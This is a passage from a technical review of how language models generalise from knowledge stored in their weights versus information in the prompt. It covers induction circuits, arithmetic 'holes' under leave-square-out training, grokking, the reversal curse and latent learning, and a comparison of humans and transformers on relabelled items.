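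According to the paper, training gives the points vectors whose arrangement contains information about the whole graph. The paper calls this geometric memory. If the weights instead stored each connection as a separate association, like entries in a dictionary, the model would have to look up many of them in turn before taking the first step. As the title indicates, it is unclear why training produces this arrangement when memorising separate connections would also fit the data.

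The comparison changes both where the information is and whether the model can practise on it, since a graph in the prompt is new each time, while in-weights learning uses a single graph. The task also tests whether a model can combine many known connections, which is a different ability from ignoring an irrelevant feature.

### Graph-like representations from a prompt

An orderly arrangement can also appear when the information is only in the prompt. In a 2025 experiment by Park and colleagues, the language model Llama-3.1-8B read random walks on a hidden four-by-four grid of words, such as "apple" and "sand", in which each step moved to a neighbouring word. As the prompt grew longer, the model got better at predicting valid next words. When the researchers plotted its internal vectors for the 16 words in two dimensions, the words formed a grid. They concluded that the model had reorganised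 its representations, which allowed it to do the task.

Arditi (2026) disputes this in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. An induction circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current word and predicts the words that followed them. In a random walk on the grid, those words are always neighbours of the current word, so the circuit can predict a valid next word without a map of the grid.

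To test the idea, Arditi switched off different sets of heads and measured how much probability the model gave to valid next words:

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid words |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | About 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 |

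The grid remained without the 32 induction heads, even though the model had become much worse at the task, so a grid-like arrangement is not enough for good predictions. The grid broke up when Arditi switched off the previous-token heads. These heads add information about each word's predecessor to its vector, and in a random walk the predecessor is always a neighbour. Arditi imitated this by giving 16 words random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round of this produced a clear grid.

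This explanation leaves open why the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads are active from the beginning of the prompt. It is also incomplete because real heads transform the information they copy, whereas Arditi's toy model simply adds it.

In the blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, which has not been peer reviewed, jackransome reports a replication suggesting that the grid helps the model predict valid words. Removing three directions that contained most of the grid reduced the probability on valid words from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions had no effect. Switching off the 32 most important copying heads reduced it to 28%, and also removing the grid directions reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. jackransome concludes that the grid is part of how these heads contribute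 to the task.

The result also has a simpler possible explanation. The three directions contain information about each word and its predecessor, which an induction circuit needs to find a match. Removing them could damage the circuit's input even if the model never used the grid as a map. The post also describes Arditi's experiment as showing that the loss of induction heads destroys the grid, but the grid survived.

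Predicting the next word in a walk is a poor way to settle this, because a model can do it by copying. A better test would ask about words that never appeared side by side, like the distant pairs in transitive inference. Arditi cites work close to this by Lepori and colleagues (2026), who found that language models represent the layout of such graphs but have difficulty using it to answer other spatial questions.

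## Arithmetic: a case where weights seem to hold examples

The ranking experiments suggest that training can leave an orderly structure in the weights, but some results on addition seem to suggest the opposite. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on more than 95% of the sums of two numbers below 100. The models often failed on the remaining sums when these formed a block. Hu and colleagues concluded that transformers rely on similar training cases to do arithmetic.

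### What the removal of examples tests

Hu and colleagues call a model case-based if removing the training examples near a question makes the model fail on it, and rule-based if removing them makes little difference. These terms also describe behaviour, not mechanism.

The partial exposure test also leaves out a combination, but one feature is enough to give the answer. When a model adds numbers, every digit matters, so it can't succeed by ignoring some of them.

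A model can be rule-based by one definition and case-based by the other. Suppose the training sums are in red or blue ink, with 12 + 13 in both colours and 42 + 57 only in red. A model that answers 99 to a blue 42 + 57 does not use the ink colour, so it is rule-based in the partial exposure test. If it is retrained without 42 + 57 or any nearby sum in either colour and then gets 42 + 57 wrong, it is case-based by Hu and colleagues' definition, even though it still does not use the ink colour.

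Failures at addition therefore don't directly contradict Chan and colleagues' finding that small transformers generalise by rules from their weights. But they limit what we can conclude from it, because a model that ignores irrelevant features may still have no general way of using the relevant ones.

### A hole in the addition table

The main dataset contains the 10,000 sums a + b in which both numbers run from 0 to 99. Hu and colleagues removed the 441 sums (21 × 21) in which both numbers are from 40 to 60, which form a square on a grid with a on one axis and b on the other. Every number still appeared elsewhere in training, as 50 does in 50 + 7. They call this method leave-square-out and give the square's side length as 20.

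They finetuned GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, OpenAI models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. When trained on a random 70% of the sums, both models got all the others right. When the square was removed from the training data, the models did well near its edges but failed towards the middle, leaving a "hole" in the grid. Moving the square moved the hole, and training on numbers up to 500 did not get rid of it. Holes also appeared in four other tasks, including addition in base 9 and a word problem about chickens and rabbits.

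GPT-2 was still 100% accurate on the held-out square when its side was 10, but accuracy fell as the side grew to 40. At side 10, the training sums closest to 50 + 50 include 50 + 44 and 50 + 56, and copying either answer would be wrong. GPT-2 must have done more than copy the nearest example, perhaps interpolating between several. "Case-based" here covers any method that works only near the training data, which is broader than exemplar-based generalisation.

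### Written working and missing digit facts

Hu and colleagues also trained the models to write out column addition before answering. This helped a great deal when the hole had a side of 20 or more, but at side 10 accuracy was slightly less reliable than when models answered directly. The models that wrote out the addition were correct in most of the hole but still failed in triangular regions.

One triangle contained 47 + 48, whose tens column requires 4 + 4 + 1. Removing the square had taken every sum of two numbers in the forties out of the training data. The models still saw 4 + 4 in the units column, but never with a carried 1 to add. They could therefore do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48.

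Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models recite steps they have seen. The failure is real, since a model that had learned a carry as "add one more" would have succeeded. However, their definition allows a rule-based model to memorise a finite set of basic facts, provided that training supplies them. They made sure that training included every number, but not every column fact, so a model that had learned column addition as a table of such facts would also fail on 47 + 48.

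In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) built a simple baseline that looks up each column's result from its two digits and the incoming carry. It got every answer right on a random split, but none right on splits that left out certain digit pairs or long chains of carries. Perfect accuracy on random held-out sums therefore shows little about whether a model can go beyond the column facts it has seen.

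To avoid this problem, Shintani trained a tiny one-layer transformer on all 10,000 two-digit sums, which include every column fact. It got 92% of them right, but only 0.08% when the same sums had leading zeros, as in 049 + 007. Adding the zero-padded versions to training raised that figure to 44%, but accuracy on genuine three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds stayed at zero.

The input numbers' hundreds digits were always 0 in training, so nothing in the data indicated that they mattered. A learner that prefers the fewest features would ignore them. Failure on longer numbers is therefore compatible with rule-based generalisation in Chan and colleagues' sense, because the model may have learned a sparse but incorrect rule.

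### Larger and pretrained models

Hu and colleagues' results changed considerably when they used larger models:

| Model | Task | Random split | Inside the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, finetuned | Addition | 100% | 100% at side 10, with a hole from side 20 |
| GPT-2-medium, finetuned | Addition | 100% | Worse than GPT-2 at side 10, generally better from side 20 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained from scratch | Base-9 addition | 92% | 30.2% |
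| GPT-3.5, finetuned | Base-9 addition | 99.98% | 97.51% |

Llama-2-7B had overfitted, since it never reached 100% accuracy even on the random split. With numbers up to 700 it did reach 100%, but it still got a large part of the removed square wrong. In base 9, where 400 comes right after 388, that model added 400 and 388 correctly but gave 500 for 400 + 400.

When Hu and colleagues instead finetuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B, there was no clear hole. They caution that pretraining may have included similar sums, or that removing other examples might have shown that the model depended on cases. The hole returned when they replaced the digits with the letters A to I, so what the model had gained from pretraining depended on ordinary digits.

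They count GPT-3.5 as case-based too, because it did slightly worse inside the square than on a random split. But the square contained 18.5% of the dataset, and the model got 97.5% of the sums in it right, so most of its answers evidently didn't depend on having seen nearby sums during finetuning.

In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the leave-square-out test on OLMo-1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters. After finetuning, its accuracy in the middle of the square was close to zero. They also tested a model of similar size that computes sines and cosines inside its attention layers, and found no obvious hole. That model had seen half as much pretraining text as OLMo-1B, so extra data probably doesn't explain the difference. A model can therefore learn arithmetic in its weights without an obvious hole, and the different architecture may be the reason.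 There appears to be no published leave-square-out test of a leading model from 2026.

### Methods between cases and a full algorithm

A model could also use shortcuts that work for most sums but not all. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". A language model writes the leftmost digit of an answer first, before it has worked out the carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) suggests that the models it tested handle this with a heuristic, estimating each carry from only the next column to the right.

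This is enough for 147 + 291, because 4 + 9 produces a carry. In 147 + 255, the tens add to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the units, which are two columns away from the hundreds. The heuristic applies to numbers the model has never seen, so removing a square need not harm it, but it will still go wrong on sums like 147 + 255.

It could also explain why Hu and colleagues' finetuned Llama-2-7B made its errors in diagonal bands that ran through both the training sums and the removed square. In base 9, the one-column estimate fails when the tens digits add up to 8, and these sums lie along a diagonal of the grid.

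More recent models have related problems. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that ten openly available language models did worse when they had to add up more quantities, often because they left out a term or counted one twice. These errors show that the models' methods are fragile, but not that the models depend on particular training examples.

### Training a model to follow written rules

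Hu and colleagues found a similar dependence on cases when the examples were in the prompt. They gave GPT-3.5 ten worked examples of base-9 addition, five of which differed from the test sum by a single digit. Removing these five reduced accuracy more than removing the five random ones. This fits the exemplar-based behaviour that Chan and colleagues found in context, though the test used only 14 sums, all chosen because the examples helped a lot.

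They then tried to teach the procedure itself through rule-following finetuning. Each prompt contained a short Python program for column addition, and the model learned to quote each line, execute it and write down the new values. Training used numbers of one to five digits.

GPT-3.5 then reached over 95% accuracy on 12-digit sums after only 100 training examples. It was already fairly good at addition, getting 46% of 15-digit sums right when it answered directly. Llama-2-7B, which had far more training examples, got about 91% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% after finetuning on ordinary written working. Both models still sometimes dropped or miscopied a digit.

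The design puts the rule in the prompt and the skill of following it in the weights, but the weights can also store the rule. When Hu and colleagues left the program out of the prompt, accuracy hardly changed as long as the model still recited the program's lines as it worked. Removing the recitation lowered accuracy much more. Each recited line becomes part of the context, so the model can retrieve a rule from its weights and then use it as if the user had supplied it.

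Later work from the same group more cleanly separates learning a particular rule from learning to follow rules. In *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) finetuned Qwen models on 76 tasks with written rules, then tested them on 12 new ones. On the new programming puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model did much better than its original version with just one worked example in the prompt. The finetuned model must have learned something about following rules in general, since the rule-following training had not stored these particular programs in its weights.

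*Beyond Single-Task* (Hu et al., 2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model reached 95% on 30-digit addition after this training and further finetuning on sums of one to five digits. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored 72%, and QwQ-32B scored 32%. The finetuned model had an advantage because it had been trained on the procedure, but its score shows that a model can learn to apply a rule far beyond the lengths it trained on.

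### Grokking and the missing block

Small transformers can also learn a general method from sums and answers alone. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found networks that first memorised their training examples, then went from chance to perfect accuracy on held-out examples much later in training. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

A common task for studying it is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 = 11. Researchers who examined trained transformers in 2023 found that they represented each number as an angle on a circle. The network can then add two numbers by adding their angles, using identities such as

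cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

where α = 2πka/59, β = 2πkb/59 and k is a whole number. This method needs an angle for each number, but no memory of any particular pair, so it should work everywhere on the grid.

Hu and colleagues trained five one-layer transformers on this task after removing a square that contained 8% of the pairs. Such a network gets all the remaining pairs right when it is trained on a random 80%. The networks trained without the square had more training data, but holes still appeared. Their accuracy on the square improved after they had memorised the training pairs, but stayed well below their training accuracy.

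Part of the difference may come from mirror pairs. In a random 80% split, about four-fifths of held-out pairs such as 30 + 35 have their mirror, 35 + 30, in the training set. A network that has learned that order doesn't matter can use the mirror's answer. The square removes both versions from the training set. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) separates held-out pairs that have a mirror in the training set in its analysis. In a random split that used a third of the pairs for training, about a third of the held-out pairs had one.

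The hole depends on a whole block of combinations being missing. It can't depend on the numbers being close in value, because each number starts with its own random vector, so 29 is no closer to 30 than to 3. Multiplying every number by 3 on the 59-hour clock keeps all the sums correct but spaces the square's 17 consecutive numbers three apart. The two versions are equivalent to an untrained network, so it should develop the same hole in both.

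Theoretical work supports the idea that networks change method during grokking. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that networks that behave like kernel models, which predict by similarity, must train on a constant fraction of all the pairs to do well at modular addition. Networks that leave this stage can generalise from substantially fewer. But a network with low average error could still fail on a whole block of pairs. If the block contained 8% of the pairs, the network could still be 92% accurate overall. Many studies of grokking still use random splits, including *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which trains on a random 20% of the pairs.

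The training signal may also determine whether a network fills in a missing block. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, the networks predicted several successive states of a row of cells. Training never scored their answers for the hidden patterns, but a wrong answer caused errors in later states that it did score. On one rule with eight of 32 patterns hidden, all ten networks recovered the missing answers. When they predicted only one step, none did, and their accuracy of 63% was about the same as always guessing the most common answer. Leave-square-out provides no such indirect signal, because no training sum depends on the answer to 47 + 48. Training on longer sums such as 47 + 48 + 5, and scoring only the final total, would provide one.

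## Facts learned by finetuning against facts in the prompt

Some of the arithmetic failures happened because the training data lacked a fact such as 4 + 4 + 1. Language models can also fail to use a fact that was in the training data if a question reverses the direction in which it was stated. The same models often answer correctly when the fact is in the prompt. This looks like the opposite of the 2022 finding that small transformers generalised by rules from their weights and by similarity from their context.

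### The reversal failure

In a 2024 paper, Berglund and colleagues reported that language models finetuned on statements of the form "A is B" could not produce A when given B, a failure they called the reversal curse. For example, a model finetuned on "B's mother is A" can't say who A's son is. It can answer when the statement is in the prompt, so it doesn't lack the logic.

A very simple model suggests why training might work in only one direction. Suppose each word x has an input vector eₓ and an output vector uₓ, and a single matrix M links them, so that the score for word y following word x is u_y · M eₓ. One training step on "A is B" changes the matrix by

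ΔM = η (u_B − ū) e_Aᵀ,

where η is the size of the step and ū is the average output vector, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives to each word. The scores in the two directions then change by

A to B: η (u_B · (u_B − ū)) (e_A · e_A)

B to A: η (u_A · (u_B − ū)) (e_A · e_B).

The first change is large. The second is close to zero if A and B are unrelated, because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so e_A · e_B is close to zero. Real transformers have many layers, so this is only an illustration, but their training also rewards predicting B after A and not the reverse.

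A statement in the prompt has no such built-in direction. The previous-token heads in an induction circuit add information about A to the vector at B's position. A later head that attends to B's position could therefore retrieve A, if it has learned to do so in training.

### Five sets of invented facts

Lampinen and colleagues compared the two sources by either finetuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on a dataset or putting the dataset in its prompt. For the largest datasets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents overlapped and very long prompts made the model less accurate. In four of the five tests, they scored the model by whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

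| Training data | Test | After finetuning | From the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities: 3,600 examples | Name the person from a description | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| Nonsense comparisons: 100 facts, 10 examples of each | Reverse the comparison | Worse than from the prompt | Noticeably better |
| Syllogisms: 69 examples | Draw the conclusion | Above chance | Much better |
| Hierarchy of 110 categories: 2,200 documents | Reverse or combine facts | Above chance on reversals | Better, except on held-out categories |
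| Invented procedure, with varying numbers of examples | Apply it to new combinations | Improves with more examples | Better when examples are few |

The celebrity dataset came from Berglund and colleagues. A sentence in it might describe Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description, while for another, the training data included both orders in separate examples. The test gave descriptions of people in the first group and compared the right name with three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%.

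The finetuned model scored near zero because it always preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence, regardless of the description. If all four names had come at the start of training sentences, it would probably have scored about 25%, which is chance. The model still couldn't use what it had learned, but part of the gap between finetuning and prompting comes from the choice of wrong answers.

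In the nonsense comparisons, the model learned facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", then had to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Putting the facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over finetuning here. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that nonsense words make long prompts harder to use. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model's accuracy with the facts in the prompt fell considerably, so the size of the advantage depends on how familiar the material looks.

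A typical syllogism was "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model had to pick the conclusion, "All troff are yomp", from six possible statements. Finetuning helped a little, but the model did much better with the examples in the prompt. The small gain from finetuning perhaps arose because some conclusions resemble what word associations would suggest. A model that has learned "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may give "All X include Z" a high probability without using any logic. That shortcut fails if the statements begin with "some".

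The hierarchy used real relations between animals and objects but replaced the words with invented ones, so dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The training documents resembled short encyclopaedia articles. A model trained on documents stating that gruds are a type of abmes and that abmes are rony should be able to infer that abmes include gruds and that gruds are rony. Each wrong answer was true of something else in the dataset, so the model couldn't rule out an answer by its wording alone.

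The finetuned model did better than chance on reversals in this dataset. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts give the model another way to infer them. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings might connect eagles with birds even if that relation appears in the training data only as "birds include eagles". The simple model above gives the same result, since words with shared properties would have overlapping vectors and e_A · e_B would no longer be close to zero.

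For some categories, the training data gave only the parent category, and the model had to infer everything else. This remained difficult with either method, but the result for the prompt may partly reflect missing information. If this was one of the datasets that Lampinen and colleagues cut to an eighth, as its length suggests, a fact that appeared in only one document had an 87.5% chance of being left out, and a fact that appeared in five had about a 50% chance.

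The invented procedure was a set of rules for rewriting mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on differentiation. It turned bˣ into xᵇ and sin into "meep", and had its own rule for products. The training examples included some products, such as exponentials times polynomials, but left out others. In this preliminary test, prompting worked better with few examples, while finetuning improved as the number of examples grew. Performance was very similar on the missing and familiar combinations, so finetuning also worked on new combinations of known parts.

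The prompt's advantage also depended on model size. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, finetuning did better than the prompt on some tests in the hierarchy, including the syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test models from other companies or reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

### Adding the inferences to the training data

Since the model drew better inferences from facts in its prompt than from facts learned by finetuning, Lampinen and colleagues used it to write additional training data. In one method, they gave a language model a single sentence and asked for rephrasings and inferences from it. Given "trillips are taller than zax", it would produce "zax are shorter than trillips". In another method, they put the whole dataset in the prompt, along with one document, and asked for all the consequences of that document. They then finetuned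 the model on the original data and the new sentences.

This raised accuracy on the celebrity reversals to about the same level as putting the facts in the prompt, and did better than the prompt on several other tests. It even helped with simple rephrasings of the training facts. Giving the model the whole dataset when it wrote the inferences generally worked best, though the difference was not large.

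Splitting the enlarged documents into separate sentences made them more useful. When a document states a fact twice in different words, the model can easily predict the second version from the first, so training on the second version changes the weights very little. When each sentence is a separate example, the model has to predict it without that help. Splitting documents that lacked the added inferences sometimes made the results worse.

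After this training, the reversed sentence may be in the training data, so the model only has to remember it. Better scores therefore don't show that the model has become better at drawing inferences from facts in its weights. The generalisation still happened in a prompt, before the training. This may be good enough for a developer, since the model does the work once and later users don't need a long prompt. But someone has to decide in advance which inferences to write down. Reversing every sentence is easy, but 2,200 documents form about 2.4 million pairs, and a question might require the model to combine any of them.

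### What training leaves unused

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that the reversal failure is one case of a wider problem. The title is a term from animal psychology for learning something that has no use at the time. In experiments from the 1920s to the 1940s, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored mazes and ignored the food and water. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right places. According to the paper, neural networks mostly lack this ability. Training stores information in their weights in a form that suits the training task, and they often can't use it for a different one.

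These experiments trained transformers from scratch, and the reversal failure still occurred, so it is not peculiar to finetuning. One dataset had 20,000 facts, covering 20 relations for each of 1,000 invented entities. Training included all the facts and the reversals of 19,800 of them, and about one training example in eight showed both directions together. The model learned the other 200 facts in the original direction, and it could reverse a fact that was in its context, but its accuracy was close to zero when it had to reverse those 200 facts from its weights.

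Another dataset consisted of 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with others. Some training examples listed a codebook's replacements, some used the codebook to encode a message, and some did both. For certain codebooks, a few replacements appeared in the list but never in a message. The model could recite the full list, and it could use those replacements when the list was in its context. Without the list, it almost always failed to encode a message that needed them. The list and the message both go from a symbol to its replacement, so reversal doesn't explain the failure.

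Lampinen and colleagues then trained models with relevant earlier examples in their context, mixed with irrelevant ones. They call this oracle retrieval because the researchers, not the model, chose the relevant examples. These models did very well on both the missing reversals and the unused replacements. Retrieving only irrelevant examples didn't help, and neither did training on larger batches without retrieval, so the benefit came from the content of the retrieved examples.

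The models also needed training to use their context flexibly. When the researchers removed training examples that contained both a fact and its reversal, retrieval raised accuracy on the missing reversals to only about 12%. A similar change to the codebooks left accuracy at about 6%. Flexible use of the context can therefore depend on a fairly small share of the training data.

Retrieval made less difference in a larger version of the semantic hierarchy, with 1,100 entities, 11,000 documents and 64 possible answers to each question. When associations between similar things pointed to the right answer, models without retrieval also did fairly well. The researchers then took the incorrect options from the same branch of the hierarchy as the correct one, so that eagles' resemblance to other birds, for example, would no longer help. Performance fell with and without retrieval, and the advantage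 of retrieval became clearer. This supports the idea that finetuned models sometimes succeed at reversals through association. If so, they are generalising by similarity from information in their weights, whereas the 2022 study found this kind of generalisation only for information in the context.

The study also included a computer version of the rat experiments. Each maze contained 20 objects, of which 15 served as goals during training. The other five were never goals, although the agent passed them many times. The agent learned either from rewards in 3,072 mazes or by imitating the best routes in 100 smaller ones. Retrieval helped it find the five objects, but it remained much less successful than with the familiar goals. Retrieval did not produce strong results when the agent learned from rewards in only 100 mazes.

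Choosing the relevant example for the model removes a difficult part of the problem. Many commercial systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents and adds them to the prompt. For a reversal, a word search may be enough to find the original fact, because the question contains one of the fact's two names. Word search would be less reliable when an answer depends on several documents that share no words with the question.

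Some evidence suggests that weights can also combine separate facts. In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes it. When asked to respond as Latent AI's model, the trained model could answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues reply that associations between the names might explain this, and that success rates in such experiments are usually low. They don't claim to know exactly where the boundary lies.

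### A comparison with artificial languages

Ghosh and colleagues reached a different overall conclusion about finetuning and prompts, but they tested a different ability. They generated strings of characters from a grammar. At its lowest level, for example, one symbol can become 3 1 or 1 2 3, and another can become 6 5 or 6 4 5. Higher levels determine how these pieces combine. The models saw valid strings without instructions and had to learn which other strings were valid.

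The researchers used 18 openly available models with between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters. They measured how well each model's loss, which is low for strings it finds probable, separated new valid strings from strings with a single error. The score is

AUC = P(loss of a random valid string < loss of a random invalid string),

with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that the model can't tell the difference, and 1 means that it always can.

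After finetuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With at most 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged from 0.59 (Llama-3) to 0.78 (Qwen). Finetuning usually did better even with equal numbers of examples, though Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B did almost as well from the prompt as after finetuning. Changing the characters but keeping the same grammar affected learning from the prompt much more than finetuning, and characters that were rare in pretraining gave the worst results. This is consistent with Gemini's trouble with nonsense names.

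The researchers also tested the models on five altered languages, made by changing one to five rules of the original grammar. Finetuning and prompts did about equally well, and both worked well only for the language with a single changed rule, in which 1 2 3 became 1 3 2. Nothing in the training strings indicated this change, so a model that had learned the original rules perfectly should have rejected 1 3 2. This is a case of concept shift, and the test measures how much a model tolerates a different grammar, unlike a reversal test, where the correct answer follows from what the model has already learned.

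Ghosh and colleagues based their finding that the two methods have similar inductive biases on the correlation between the same model's losses on the same strings after finetuning and from a prompt. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. A positive correlation shows that the same strings tend to have higher losses under both methods, which could happen because both start from the same pretrained model. Unlike the partial exposure test, it doesn't show which of two patterns each method would follow when the examples fit both.

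### Whether the comparisons were fair

Ghosh and colleagues set three conditions for a fair comparison of finetuning and prompting. The task must be precisely defined and new to the model. Both methods must get the same data, and each must run at its best settings. The score must mean the same thing for both, which rules out comparing raw losses, because finetuning changes the model and a prompt changes its input.

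The experiments with Gemini meet the first condition quite well, because the researchers invented the facts and the model was near chance on the reversals and syllogisms before training. Most of the scores also meet the third condition, since they compare right and wrong answers within the same model. The data were not always equal, because some prompts contained only an eighth of the documents. This would have put the prompt at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why the prompt usually gave better results than finetuning.

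The amount of finetuning is a more serious concern. Lampinen and colleagues used 8 or 16 examples per step, so their finetuning generally covered at most 16,000 examples, or fewer than five passes through the celebrity dataset. Ghosh and colleagues allowed up to 50 passes, used the best result, and criticise earlier work that stopped after two to five. Longer training might have improved some of Gemini's scores, but it probably wouldn't have fixed the reversals, since the models trained from scratch still failed on them after learning the original facts.

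Oracle retrieval doesn't meet the condition of equal resources, because only one model gets the relevant example at test time. It shows what becomes possible when the right information is in the context, rather than comparing two practical methods. The 2022 experiment on small transformers doesn't meet the condition either, since the networks were trained on far more data than they were given in context.

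### Rules and exceptions in ordinary text

*LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) studied how models learn general statements about categories, such as "aeroplanes are fast". Such statements are close to what people usually mean by rules, but learning them differs from rule-based generalisation in the 2022 sense. The study tested only knowledge in the weights and did not compare it with knowledge learned from examples in the prompt.

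The researchers scored how strongly a model predicts the word "fast" by subtracting the log probability of its most likely next word from the log probability of "fast". The score is zero when "fast" is the most likely word and negative otherwise. It should be highest for aeroplanes with strong engines, lower for aeroplanes in general and red aeroplanes, which should score about the same, lower still for aeroplanes with broken engines, and lowest for "slow aeroplanes". For each neighbouring pair, the researchers counted how often a model's scores matched this ranking.

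The study tested 199 combinations of a category and a property on Pythia and OLMo 3, two families of models with public training data. The smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, ranked the general statement at least as high as the version with an irrelevant detail in 71.4% of cases. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters did so in 95.5%. But larger models were worse at ranking a statement higher when the context supported it. The smallest Pythia model did this in 81.9% of cases, and the largest models in about half. All the models usually failed to rank a weakening context, such as broken engines, above a direct contradiction.

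The 95.5% doesn't show that large models have learned to ignore irrelevant details. A model passes whenever "fast" is at least about as likely after "aeroplanes are" as after "red aeroplanes are", so it would pass even if adding "red" made "fast" much less likely. A test of whether a model ignores colour would have to count a large change in either direction as a failure.

Mun and colleagues also trained a model with 68 million parameters on children's stories, to which they added facts about two invented categories, such as that "pezzdens" were fast. They varied how the text expressed these facts and averaged the results from the last quarter of training.

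When the added text only repeated the general statement, the model ranked that statement at or above versions with irrelevant details 90% of the time, but a context that should strengthen the statement did so only 3% of the time. Text that explained when the property was stronger or weaker raised the 3% figure to 62% but lowered the 90% figure to 35%. Text that gave only exceptions, without explaining them, largely erased the general statement. A mixture of all the types gave the best overall result, 51%, but this was only slightly better than some of the others.

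The results from the public models agree with these in direction, but most of the correlations with their training data were weak and not statistically significant. The controlled experiment is better evidence that the wording of the training text matters, though it involved only two invented categories and one small model. A developer who wants a model to apply a rule sensibly should probably include explained exceptions in the finetuning data, not just more copies of the rule.

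### Ignoring a feature and using a fact in a new way

A difference between the two tasks explains most of the apparent contradiction. The partial exposure test requires the model to produce a label, as training did, while a reversal requires it to use a fact in a way it never did during training. A model finetuned on descriptions of vessels, each followed by the word "dovel" or "not a dovel", might correctly ignore colour when it classifies a red cup with two handles. But it might be unable to finish the sentence "A dovel is a vessel with".

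Other results also suggest that models can apply a task learned in their weights to new inputs, while a particular fact often remains tied to the task it was used for in training. After finetuning, Gemini handled new combinations in the invented procedure about as well as familiar ones. The network that learned a ranking in its weights could compare distant items, but it was always answering the same kind of question. The models in the codebook experiment failed when they had to use a known replacement for a new purpose.

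Differences in training also explain why the context looks inflexible in one study and flexible in another. The 2022 experiment trained its small transformers only to find a match. A pretrained language model has been trained on many documents that rephrase a statement, reverse it or draw conclusions from it, and it can apply what it learned to a new prompt. The drop to 12% when *Latent learning* removed this kind of training supports this explanation. But the reversal failure occurs in both finetuning and training from scratch, so the difference between them can't explain it.

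It is harder to explain why training sometimes organises separate facts into a useful whole. Small transformers arranged ranked items along a line and memorised graphs in a form that let them find new paths, but training on 19,800 reversals didn't produce a general ability to reverse stored facts. Weight decay may favour a line when every comparison shares the same ordering, because a line can then represent them all with smaller weights, while unrelated pairs of names have no shared structure that would allow this. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain the graphs. These studies also don't show whether a finetuned language model would follow a sparse rule in the partial exposure test, because none of them ran that test on one.

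## Which source wins when weights and context disagree

The 2022 experiments on small transformers gave each network only one usable source, either the weights or the context, but a model in everyday use often has both. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, give the example of the name "Alan", which usually comes before "Turing" in computer science books but sometimes before another surname, such as "Baker". If a document has already mentioned Alan Baker twice, the weights make "Turing" more likely, while the context makes "Baker" more likely. We need to know which source drives the answer before we can apply a claim about how models generalise from each one.

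### A familiar item with a new label

Researchers can test which source wins by giving an item a different label in the prompt from the fixed label it had in training. Suppose a model learned to label a picture 4, and the prompt labels it 7. If the model answers 7, it is using the context, and if it answers 4, it is using its weights. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave this test to both people and small transformers in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*. Their experiments involved 530 people in total.

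On each trial, a participant saw a picture inside a ring of seven pictures alternating with seven digits. During training, one picture in the ring matched the one in the middle, and the correct answer was always the digit three steps clockwise from the match. Participants were not told this rule, but they saw the correct answer after pressing a digit. Each middle picture also had the same correct digit throughout training, so participants could succeed either by remembering each picture's digit or by discovering the rule.

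After 150 training trials, each person took three tests without feedback. One test used new pictures, so people could find the answer only from the ring. Another showed a picture from training with no copy in the ring, so they could rely only on memory. In the third, the relabelling test, the ring contained a copy of a familiar picture, but the digit three steps on was different from the one in training.

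The groups differed in how often pictures were repeated in training. The frequency of the k-th most common picture was proportional to 1/k^α (a Zipf distribution). With α = 0, all 150 pictures were different. The most common picture appeared 25 times with α = 1, 92 times with α = 2 and 139 times with α = 4. The transformers had two attention layers and learned an equivalent task with lists of numbers instead of pictures. Guessing would score 10%.

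| Learner | Training data | New picture, answer in the ring | Familiar picture, answer only in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | All different (α = 0) | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| People | Mostly one picture (α = 4) | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| Transformers | All different (α = 0) | Near 100% | About 10% |
| Transformers | Mostly one item (α = 4) | About 10% | Near 100% |

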